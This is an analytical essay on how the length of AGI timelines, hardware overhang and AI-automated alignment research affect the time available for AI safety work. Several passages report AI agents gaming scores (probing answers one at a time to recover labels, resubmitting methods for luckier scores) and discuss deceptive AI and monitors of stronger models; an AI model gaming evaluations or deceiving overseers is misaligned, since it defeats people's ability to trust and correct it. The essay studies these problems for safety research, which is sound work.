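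Waiting therefore works only if the last stage, when near-AGI systems exist, is long. Suppose the number of researchers stays constant and a year with near-AGI systems is as useful for safety research as ten earlier years, in line with Ord's guess.

| Total wait | Part of it with near-AGI systems | Value in early years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 years | 28 |
| 10 years | 4 years | 46 |
| 20 years | 2 years | 38 |
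| 20 years | 6 months | 24.5 |

Doubling the wait for AGI from 10 to 20 years makes it about a third more valuable to safety research if all the extra years come early. Adding two years to the end of the 10-year wait would add almost twice as much value. If a late breakthrough leaves only six months with near-AGI systems, the 20-year wait is worth less than a 10-year wait with two years of such systems. Safety research therefore benefits much more if AGI is hard because the final improvements are slow than if it is hard because one idea is missing.

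### What people cannot do in a final rush

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses "endgame safety" to mean work left until just before powerful AGI algorithms are running, or even afterwards. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, he accepts that some of this work is unavoidable, since nobody can check what a bug in a particular line of AGI code would do before someone has written the line. But he objects to the argument that resources should be saved for the endgame because researchers will know more by then.

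Researchers who are close to deploying AGI will know more than researchers do now, but they will be short of time, because if they don't deploy it soon, someone less careful probably will. Hiring more people can't make up for this, for the reasons Soares gives, and complex tools also take time to build and debug. New concepts can take years to gain acceptance, as Byrnes notes of evolution and plate tectonics.

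A rush also makes the late experiments less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of safety research is risk evaluation, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or auditing them for hidden aims. Learning that a system is unsafe does little good if nobody can stop its release. A late year therefore has its tenfold value only if developers can act on what they learn in it.

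Byrnes also argues that early hints about safety can influence which kind of AGI people build. Once one route to AGI is widely known and nearly complete, developers on other routes will struggle to catch up. He imagines a researcher who has the code of an early AGI that reliably deceives people. The researcher can't learn how to remove the deception just by observing it. A quick fix might only make the system better at not getting caught, and the real solution might be to abandon the approach and start again, but there would be no time to do so.

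This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave most of the work until late, because the best experiments would come after the choice they should inform. But nearsightedness also makes the choice hard to influence early. Conjecture's staff believe that AI's present direction was settled around the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, when scaling became prominent. If so, anyone who wanted to steer developers towards a safer design would have needed convincing results before then, without the large language models that researchers now use for most of their experiments.

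Early work can also prepare people to use AI's help well in the endgame. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two models of how human research combines with later help from AI. If the two add, today's direct research matters little. If they multiply, each unit of research experience gained today is worth ten in the endgame, because experienced researchers can supervise and judge what the AI produces.

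Byrnes also rejects the idea of starting the endgame sooner to get on with its work. He writes that this is like having every safety researcher hibernate for some years and then carry on. A commenter knew of nobody who seriously held that view. Byrnes also answers a more sensible version, in which an earlier endgame would be less rushed because takeoff would be slower. He thinks this argument depends on predicting which bottlenecks researchers will meet first, and that such predictions are very difficult. Another commenter agreed with Byrnes but argued that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, alignment research would at some point have stopped making progress. The commenter thought the field was still very far from that point.

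### Findings that needed newer models

Researchers could probably have found emergent misalignment, reported in February 2025, at least a year sooner if they had thought to look for it. The experiment only requires training a language model further, which customers could already do with GPT-3 in 2021. The result would have been hard to interpret then, because a model has to give coherent and normally harmless answers before anyone can notice that it has become malicious, but assistants that gave such answers were common by 2023.

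Two studies listed in OpenAI's *Research and releases* would have been much harder to do early. The first examines how training and architecture affect whether a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, is useful for oversight. Researchers could get models to write out their reasoning by 2022, but OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length only in 2024, and before that nobody could have measured how such training affects the text. The second compares agents' behaviour in safety evaluations with their behaviour in ordinary use, and examines how much the difference depends on what models think an evaluation is for. That requires agents in ordinary use and models that can infer why someone is testing them.

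Long before anyone could run this second study, people had worried about an AI that behaves well only while someone is watching. They could have designed the comparison then, but not run it. Three cases are too few to estimate a ratio between early and late years, but they suggest that the ratio is much higher for measurement than for ideas. They also suggest that some discoveries came late simply because nobody had tried the experiment.

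### If language models stall

If AGI takes another 20 years, a likely reason is that progress in language models stalls and developers have to find a different basic way of building AI. Some of the safety research done before that change would lose its value.

Methods that rely on reading a model's chain of thought are the most vulnerable to a change in how AI systems are built, because they can't be used on a system that doesn't reason in words. Interpretability would be less affected if the new systems were still neural networks. Researchers would have to map the new networks from scratch, but could keep some of their tools. RLHF has already carried over to a new kind of system once, since researchers used it on Atari games and simulated robots before they applied it to language models. Even so, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, researchers expect RLHF to work only up to a certain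 level of capability.

AI control, which tries to limit the harm a system can do even if its aims are bad, depends less on how the system thinks. Restricting what a system can access would be useful in any paradigm, although control methods also work only up to some level of capability. Laws and international agreements should transfer best to a new paradigm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that several catastrophic risks need social remedies, such as an agreement between the United States and China that removes the incentive for the loser of an AGI race to start a war. Such remedies take a long time to arrange, and better AI models alone will not produce them, so a year spent on them early may be worth nearly as much as a year spent late.

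Researchers can move too. Forethought points out that work aimed at short timelines builds a community that could turn to other problems if AGI takes longer. How quickly they could make up for lost results depends on the field's growth. Suppose the total work done so far keeps growing by 20% a year, and a new paradigm makes a fraction f of it useless. The years needed to replace what was lost are

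ln(1 + f) / ln(1.2).

If half the work becomes useless, the field can replace it in a little over two years. Replacing all of it would take less than four years, because a growing field has done much of its work recently. This assumes that the new work is shareable and that researchers can study the new systems straight away. A paradigm change would then be a setback if it came 15 years before AGI, but could be a disaster if it came one year before.

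Byrnes expects something closer to the second case. He thinks, without being very confident, that AGI still requires important insights. He also thinks the world already has far more computing power than AGI will need once somebody knows how to build it. On that view, a long wait could end with very little time to study the dangerous systems, as in the last row of the table above. Researchers therefore have to make good use of the years before those insights arrive, and Byrnes says they have plenty of useful open problems to work on. Since he could be wrong about the missing insights, he also wants some people to plan for the possibility that the endgame has already begun.

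One of his reasons in 2023 for expecting new algorithms was that reinforcement learning works very well in human brains but people could not get it to work well in AI. Companies have since used it to train language models to reason and write code, which weakens this example. It still partly holds, because people learn from far less experience than those models do.

A new paradigm could also be harder to align. Forethought suggests that the current one might be unusually safe, because language models learn from human writing what people value, and later training can build on that. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would not have learned this. Developers keep this advantage if language models lead to AGI soon, but may lose it if progress on language models stalls and AGI comes from a different paradigm.

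In the discussion of their post, Conjecture's staff, by contrast, ranked today's large general models among the worse paradigms for safety. They thought systems that split problems into parts for smaller networks to solve would have been better, but that pure reinforcement learning without language would be even worse. Both groups would therefore have reason to worry if systems in the next paradigm learned mainly by trial and error. But developers could probably still train those systems on human writing, so the comparison with StarCraft seems too pessimistic.

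Forethought still thinks the overall risk of AI takeover is probably lower on longer timelines, because it expects more knowledge, more resources and a slower takeoff. The first two are fairly safe assumptions, but the third depends on why AGI took so long. If every improvement is slow and expensive, takeoff should be slow as well. If Byrnes is right that an insight is missing and computing power is plentiful, takeoff could be fast even after decades.

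### If AGI and alignment need the same discovery

A missing insight could delay safety research along with AGI. Suppose both need a theory of how a system forms concepts and aims from its experience. Someone with that theory might be able to build such a system and predict what aims it would form.

In reply to a commenter, Byrnes imagines a piece of secret knowledge that is a key ingredient for AGI and would also let a safety researcher work out a new alignment idea. He would not share it. He argues that somebody will publish it sooner or later, and the researcher can do other useful work until then. If a company such as DeepMind discovers it and keeps it secret, he adds, the company's own safety team can use it, and the company can go more slowly.

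Suppose AGI and alignment both depend on the same undiscovered theory, and that once it is found, AGI takes another three years and alignment another ten (the numbers are invented). If finding the theory takes 15 years, AGI arrives in year 18 and alignment is solved in year 25. If it takes 30 years, the dates are year 33 and year 40. Alignment is seven years late in both cases, so the extra time helps only if researchers use it to shorten the ten years of alignment work. Byrnes recommends planning for each possible answer to an open question about how AGI will work. If such plans cut the ten years to two, alignment would be solved a year before AGI arrives.

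AGI may not need a theory of how minds work. Evolution produced intelligence without one, and developers can keep any change that improves a model's score without knowing why it works. Trial and error is less reliable for alignment, because people need to know what a system will do when nobody is scoring it, and training away the deception they detect may leave other deception in place. If alignment needs the theory and AGI does not, a harder theory would delay alignment without delaying AGI, which would be the worst outcome for safety research.

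Alternatively, human writing may already have given models most of the understanding of human values they need, and developers may be able to make up for the rest with control methods and careful testing. If AGI still required a theory of minds, safety research would gain every year the theory took to develop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that nobody can have decisive evidence about how technically difficult alignment is until sufficiently capable systems exist, so researchers may not learn which case they are in until late.

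Even if both problems need the theory, waiting for it could make AGI safer in a way that comparing dates doesn't capture. Developers who had to understand minds before they could build one would understand their system much better than the developers of today's language models understand theirs.

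## When AI does the research on both sides

Calendar years are a good measure of the time left before AGI as long as people do the research. Once AI systems do much of it, one calendar year can contain several years' worth of research, so an AGI problem that would have taken people 20 years could take four. Capabilities research may speed up more than safety research. Whether time favours safety therefore depends on how much work each field has left and how much AI speeds it up.

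### How fast safety research has to go

Let C be the number of years of capabilities research left before AGI at the old pace, when people did the work, and let S be the number of years of safety research left at the old pace. If AI makes capabilities research c times as fast and safety research s times as fast, AGI arrives after C/c calendar years and safety research finishes after S/s. Safety research is ready in time if S/s is no larger than C/c, which is the same as

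s/c ≥ S/C.

So safety's speed-up divided by the capabilities speed-up must be at least the ratio of the work each has left.

Suppose capabilities research needs four more years at the old pace and safety research needs six, or 1.5 times as long. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research, roughly the change METR estimated at Anthropic, two calendar years remain and safety research has to go three times as fast. Now suppose one of the six years is work that nobody can speed up, such as negotiating an agreement. The other five years of work must then fit into the one remaining calendar year, so they have to go five times as fast.

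| Capabilities speed-up | Time until AGI | Safety speed-up needed | Speed-up needed for the other five years if nobody can hurry one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 years | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 16 months | 4.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 year | 6 | Impossible |

If AI speeds up both fields equally, safety research still finishes late, but by less time. In this example, it would be two years late without AI and one year late if AI made both fields twice as fast.

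The condition also shows how the difficulty of AGI can stop giving safety research enough time. Suppose that, with human researchers, AGI would take 20 more years and safety research would take 15, including five years of work that can't be sped up. Safety research would then finish five years before AGI arrives. If AI makes capabilities research five times as fast, AGI arrives after four years, while safety research still takes at least five, however much AI speeds up the rest of it.

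### Why capabilities research may speed up more

Patel argued that AI research suits automation because a computer can check the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Much capabilities research is crisp, but safety research requires a fuzzy judgement. Researchers cannot put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does, so they study substitutes, such as its honesty in a test or the behaviour of a weaker model, and must judge what the results mean for the real system.

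If AI makes a share p of a field's work k times as fast and leaves the rest at the old pace, the field as a whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/k).

Suppose AI does crisp work ten times as fast, and that 90% of capabilities research is crisp but only half of safety research is. These numbers are again invented. Capabilities research would then go 5.3 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the crisp half of safety research instantly, safety research would only go twice as fast.

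Nobody has measured these shares. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into experiments, conceptual research on what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work on making particular systems more aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI. If Soares is right that missing concepts hold the field back, AI is speeding up the part of the work that was already fastest. The share it can speed up may still look large, because most published safety papers report experiments.

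### Choosing experiments

Both fields also need computing power to test ideas, and a researcher who chooses experiments well needs less of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill with eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test designs experiments and interprets results but writes no code. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments one at a time on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task is the baseline.

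A model that reaches the expert's score in half the chip time has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Their final scores, regardless of chip time used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So AI has become much quicker at matching experts, but its ability to go beyond them has grown no faster than before.

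The multiplier matters for serial time because better choices reduce the number of rounds in which each experiment has to wait for the last, while more chips let a researcher run more experiments at once. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's August settings, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill on one chip carries over to research at a leading company.

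To see how much the models relied on a clear score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and its definition on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had not tried the harder version. But if a halving is typical, AI gets only half as much out of computing power on problems without a score, and safety research has more of those.

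The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of 540 AI submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so this is weak evidence about AI's limits.

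### AI agents on alignment problems

Anthropic has published the best direct tests of AI on alignment research. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This resembles the problem people will have in supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

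Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could share findings and code, then worked for five days and reached 0.97. Their combined work took 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The result depended partly on the models and data the agents had. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but their second-best method made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, it produced no significant improvement. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also acknowledges that the company chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

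A broader test followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had agents work on ten failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

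On all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, covering seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. It does show that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

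Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Both scores cover only failures that people already know how to measure.

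### Research without a score

AI agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what counts as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of the central questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional credit for chips. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

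The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested the hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

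The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. There were only two papers, although a different model made nearly all the same mistakes when it repeated one of the projects. Newer models may also do better, since Opus 4.8 has a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, well below that of Opus 5.5. But TasteVal gives models a fixed problem and a score, so a higher multiplier does not show that they would recognise a dead end in an open-ended project.

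*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a different test with a similar name, measures how well models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing correctly on 60% of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would score 77%. Estimated agreement between people was only 53% before they discussed their disagreements, and it rose to 77% after discussion and the removal of close or uncertain cases. Training AI to judge such proposals is therefore hard partly because human judgements are an unreliable standard.

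### How AI labour could help safety research catch up

In the optimistic case, safety research will get an enormous amount of skilled labour when it needs it most. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a particular job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for. The shortage of mentors would then matter far less, and funders could use money that human organisations could not have spent in time.

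Running many experiments may even make up for weak judgement. Anthropic suggests that agents able to run many cheap experiments could find by brute force what a researcher with better judgement would have found more directly. In Chen and colleagues' test, giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. This is good evidence for problems with a reliable score, where a bad idea takes half an hour of chip time to test. Without such a score, someone still has to judge which results are good.

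AI could also speed up the thinking in a serial chain. If a chain in Soares's model takes people 25 years and consists entirely of thought, AI that thinks ten times as fast would finish it in two and a half years. Experiments would still take time, but accurate predictions could replace some of them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models' accuracy was about halfway between what you would get by assuming that the last score would repeat and the best that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of that gap by October 2030, which would be too late to help if AGI arrives in 2027.

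Progress also would not require the decades-long wait for a new generation of researchers that Soares feared, but copies of one model may all favour the same ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy used the same basic approach. Wen and colleagues' agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas unless each received a different starting direction. Even different directions cannot supply a concept that none of the agents would think of.

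### Errors that nobody notices

Speed is useful only if the results are right. In the weak-to-strong test, some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, instead of relying on the teacher's guidance. None of the human researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the first ones.

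Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods the team reported came from cheating. The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An AI with bad aims of its own would be much more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, which would make it hard to trust its work on its successors.

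Bowkis and colleagues argue that research by AI could fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Developers train AI on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be ones that people miss. Some may look nothing like human mistakes. Agents with the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes, which makes a large body of evidence from them weaker than it looks.

Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they would all miss the AI if it were false, the chance is at least 10%. Adding more studies that rely on the same assumption would not bring the chance below 10%.

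Other sciences recover from shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to give it up. In alignment, researchers might discover a shared mistake only when a released system causes a catastrophe. Until then, they would have believed that the safety work was finished, and they would have overestimated how much it had sped up.

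Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make undetected errors too, and nobody has yet measured whether AI's errors in safety research are harder to find. Ordinary checks worked well in Anthropic's first test, where new data and a larger model exposed the limits of methods that had looked excellent. But those checks also needed a score. Where work is too fuzzy to score, people would have to train AI on easier tasks and hope that its reliability carries over, or break a hard judgement into parts they can check. Bowkis and colleagues regard both as unsolved research problems.

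The timing of the speed-ups matters too. In the worked example, suppose AI doubles the capabilities pace at once but takes a year to become useful for safety. That leaves one calendar year for five years of safety work, so safety research again has to go five times as fast. Chen and colleagues warn that while their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If so, alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

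### Why a slow takeoff matters more than a late start

A late start to takeoff adds years in which people do nearly all the safety research, while a slow takeoff adds years in which AI can do much of it and people can still control the AI. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast, one more year of slow takeoff produces as much research as ten more years before takeoff, assuming the field stays the same size. If the field instead grew by 21% a year, those ten earlier years would produce as much as about 27 years at its starting size, which a slow takeoff could match in less than three years.

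People also need time to decide whether to trust each new generation of AI. Bowkis and colleagues describe a common plan in which each generation helps to align the next, starting from one that people have good reason to trust. Suppose a team needs three months to test a new model before relying on its safety work. If a stronger model arrives every year, the tested one has nine months to help prepare for its successor, but if one arrives every two months, each model is out of date before its test ends.

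A fast takeoff also widens the gap between the strongest model that people trust and the strongest model that exists. Forethought notes that the most promising ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones and to protect important systems from them. Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the version of Opus 4.8 it worked on, so its success is little evidence that a model could align a far more capable one.

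AI labour also gets cheaper with more time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the $18,000 weak-to-strong project would cost about $1,100 two years later. Costs would fall just as fast for capabilities researchers, but a safety team on a fixed budget could afford 16 times as many attempts before the critical point.

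If AGI comes late, a slow takeoff is somewhat more likely. Forethought expects AI to automate software research before chip design and chip production, which improve more slowly. If the feedback loop from AI improving its own software is too weak to drive takeoff alone, AGI will probably come later, and the speed of takeoff will depend more on the slower feedback loops in chip design and production. Takeoff could still be fast if AGI depends on a missing insight, as Byrnes expects.

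People can still use the years before takeoff to make AI's help more effective, by building many of the measures that safety research will need. Agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure, and Anthropic expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from finding ideas to evaluating them. If AI does crisp work ten times as fast, good measures that raised the crisp share of safety research from 50% to 75% would increase the whole field's speed-up from 1.8-fold to 3.1-fold, just above the threefold speed-up in the worked example.

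## What else changes during a longer wait

A longer wait for AGI gives safety researchers more time, but during that time companies will keep buying chips, other technologies may become more dangerous, and new developers and governments will enter the field. Each of these changes could offset some of what safety research gains. How much they offset depends partly on why AGI is late, because conditions will differ if AGI is hard to build rather than banned.

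### Chips that accumulate

A hardware overhang is computing power that builds up while something holds AI development back, and that developers can then use all at once. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, the computing power added each quarter would grow about sixfold in two years. Whoever built AGI then could run more copies of it and more experiments to improve it, so takeoff could be faster than if AGI had come two years earlier.

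Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this effect. Takeoff begins with the Automated Coder and ends with TED-AI. Without a pause it takes 18 months, a figure that comes from the AI Futures Project. At a given level of AI ability, research speed is proportional to the square root of the computing power spent on it. Gan assumes that computing power grows fourfold a year, so new chips alone double the speed of research every year. Call this yearly growth in speed b. If developers pause for D years at the Automated Coder while chips keep accumulating, the takeoff that follows takes

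log_b(b^1.5 + b^D − 1) − D years.

| Length of pause | Takeoff afterwards if computing power grows 4-fold a year | Takeoff afterwards if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months | 13 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 2.5 months |

During a five-year pause, safety researchers could study the Automated Coder and use it in their work. They would then have only a month or two to study all the more capable systems. The AI Futures Project has itself proposed a five-year pause, though at a later stage. It warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could make takeoff very fast once the agreement ends.

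In Gan's scenario, the shorter takeoff can be safer. Some of the danger builds up each month that an AI of a given ability is in use, and some comes with each increase in ability. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, because the world spends fewer months with the most dangerous systems. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance, because the world then spends the pause with a more dangerous system.

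The result for early pauses assumes that an increase in ability is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. Gan acknowledges that if faster increases are more dangerous, catching up could raise the risk. They probably are, since a team that needs three months to test each new model could not finish one test during a one-month takeoff.

Better algorithms can accumulate too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps that might do so would have to be 10 to 100 times lower than what companies used to train leading models in 2025.

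The overhang argument assumes that chip production continues at the same pace while AI development slows, but production might slow too, because companies buy chips to build and sell better AI. New computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, so supply seems to follow demand. Building data centres also increasingly requires outside money. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders would be less willing to finance data centres if a law stopped companies from training the models whose revenue was meant to repay the loans. Existing models would still have customers, so chip production would probably slow rather than stop. If it did stop for the whole pause, the takeoff afterwards would last the full 18 months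 in Gan's model.

Another objection to the overhang argument, from Byrnes, is that nobody can predict the order of the bottlenecks. If chips are the last bottleneck, developers will use each new chip as it arrives and none will pile up. If the last bottleneck is an idea, enough chips for a fast takeoff may already exist, as Byrnes believes, and adding more would change little. He uses neuroscience to show how fragile such arguments are. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, thinks a better understanding of the brain would be bad because it would shorten the final stage before AGI. But Byrnes points out that anyone who wants that stage to start before more chips accumulate should want this understanding now.

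### Late because it is hard, or late because someone stopped it

A shortage of chips can delay AGI without creating an overhang, because developers would have no stockpile of unused chips when the delay ends. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models METR's time horizon as a product of computing power and algorithms, where progress in algorithms itself requires computing power for experiments. Using OpenAI's forecasts of its spending up to 2030, in which growth slows, it predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. That would give safety researchers four more years. The forecast assumes that AI does not set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone.

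A delay caused by the difficulty of building AGI is also evidence about takeoff. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is good enough at improving itself to cause a fast takeoff. Suppose also that developers working without restrictions have an 80% chance of building AGI within ten years if it is, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Ten years of unsuccessful work would then lower the chance of a fast takeoff to 25%. If a treaty had stopped the work for those ten years, the chance would still be 50%, because nobody would have tried to build AGI.

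So a long wait caused by the difficulty of building AGI is some reason to expect a slower takeoff, unless AGI depends on one missing idea. An imposed delay doesn't provide such a reason, but it can still be worthwhile. Its supporters have to show that the time itself is useful, and they need a plan for the chips.

### Risks that accrue every year

A longer wait for AGI also means more years in which another disaster could happen. Researchers call nuclear war a state risk, because the danger accumulates for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. The arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans, is a step risk, which comes with a single event. A superintelligence with good aims could greatly reduce the other dangers, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer.

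*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a simple model to compare the AI risk that a delay removes with the other risks it adds. In the model, a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and each year of alignment research lowers that chance by one percentage point. McAleese takes estimates of the other risks from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. State risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids add up to about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay removes over 300 times as much risk as it adds. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

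Whether a longer wait is safer also depends on the risks from other new technologies. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and McAleese combines this with Ord's figures for unforeseen and other human-made risks to get about 8%. Ord's estimate for AI is 10%. McAleese concludes that delaying superintelligence lowers total risk if the danger from these other technologies is low or falling, but that building it earlier might be safer if that danger is high or rising. Another option is to slow down all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, which would give alignment research more time without increasing the other risks.

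The case for delay is stronger on McAleese's own numbers than this conclusion suggests. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the risk that a year of alignment research removes. Delay would lose most of its advantage only if nearly all of that 8% fell within a single decade. Ord's 10% also fits badly with the rest of the model, in which a superintelligence built in 2041 would still carry a 31% risk.

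Several inputs have changed since 2022:

| Input | McAleese's figure | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Likely date of AGI | Two forecasts of 2040 and 2041 | Medians now range from 2027 to about 2050, for different milestones |
| Risk removed by a year of alignment research | 1 percentage point | The field grew from about 400 people to 1,100 by 2025, and AI now does some of the research |
| State risk | 0.003% a year | AI already in use may add to it |

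If progress were proportional to the number of people, a year of research would now remove nearly three points, which strengthens the case for waiting. The state risk is harder to update. McAleese judged the AI of 2022 too weak to be a significant existential risk, so waiting at that level added almost no risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, destabilise politics or help start a major war. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that standing still is not safe once a risky technology exists, and find that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. This is a stronger argument against stopping all technology than against delaying AGI while protective technologies advance.

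### Whose losses count

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derives a rule for when to stop waiting. Let m be the yearly chance of extinction from everything else, and let the risk from deploying superintelligence fall at a rate r per year. Waiting helps as long as the proportional rise in the chance of a safe deployment is greater than m. The two become equal when the deployment risk has fallen to

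m / (m + r).

If m is 0.1% and the deployment risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until that risk reaches about 1%. Binder adds that a government afraid for its own survival will use a higher m and so accept more risk. Publishing a safety technique could then backfire by making deployment safe enough for that government to go ahead while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

Bostrom asks a different question, which is what launch date would give people alive today the most years of life. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch medicine would keep their death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching is better whenever the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If people can choose the date, with p as the risk today, the best wait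 is

(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] years,

where m₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year and m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. With a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little and people should launch at once. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years.

Binder's and Bostrom's calculations have almost the same form. Their answers differ mainly because the yearly loss from waiting is far larger when the calculation includes every ordinary death. In each row below, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

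| Whose loss counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's, with McAleese's state risks only | 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years |
| Humanity's, in Binder's example | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| A government's, if it sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| That of people alive today, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |

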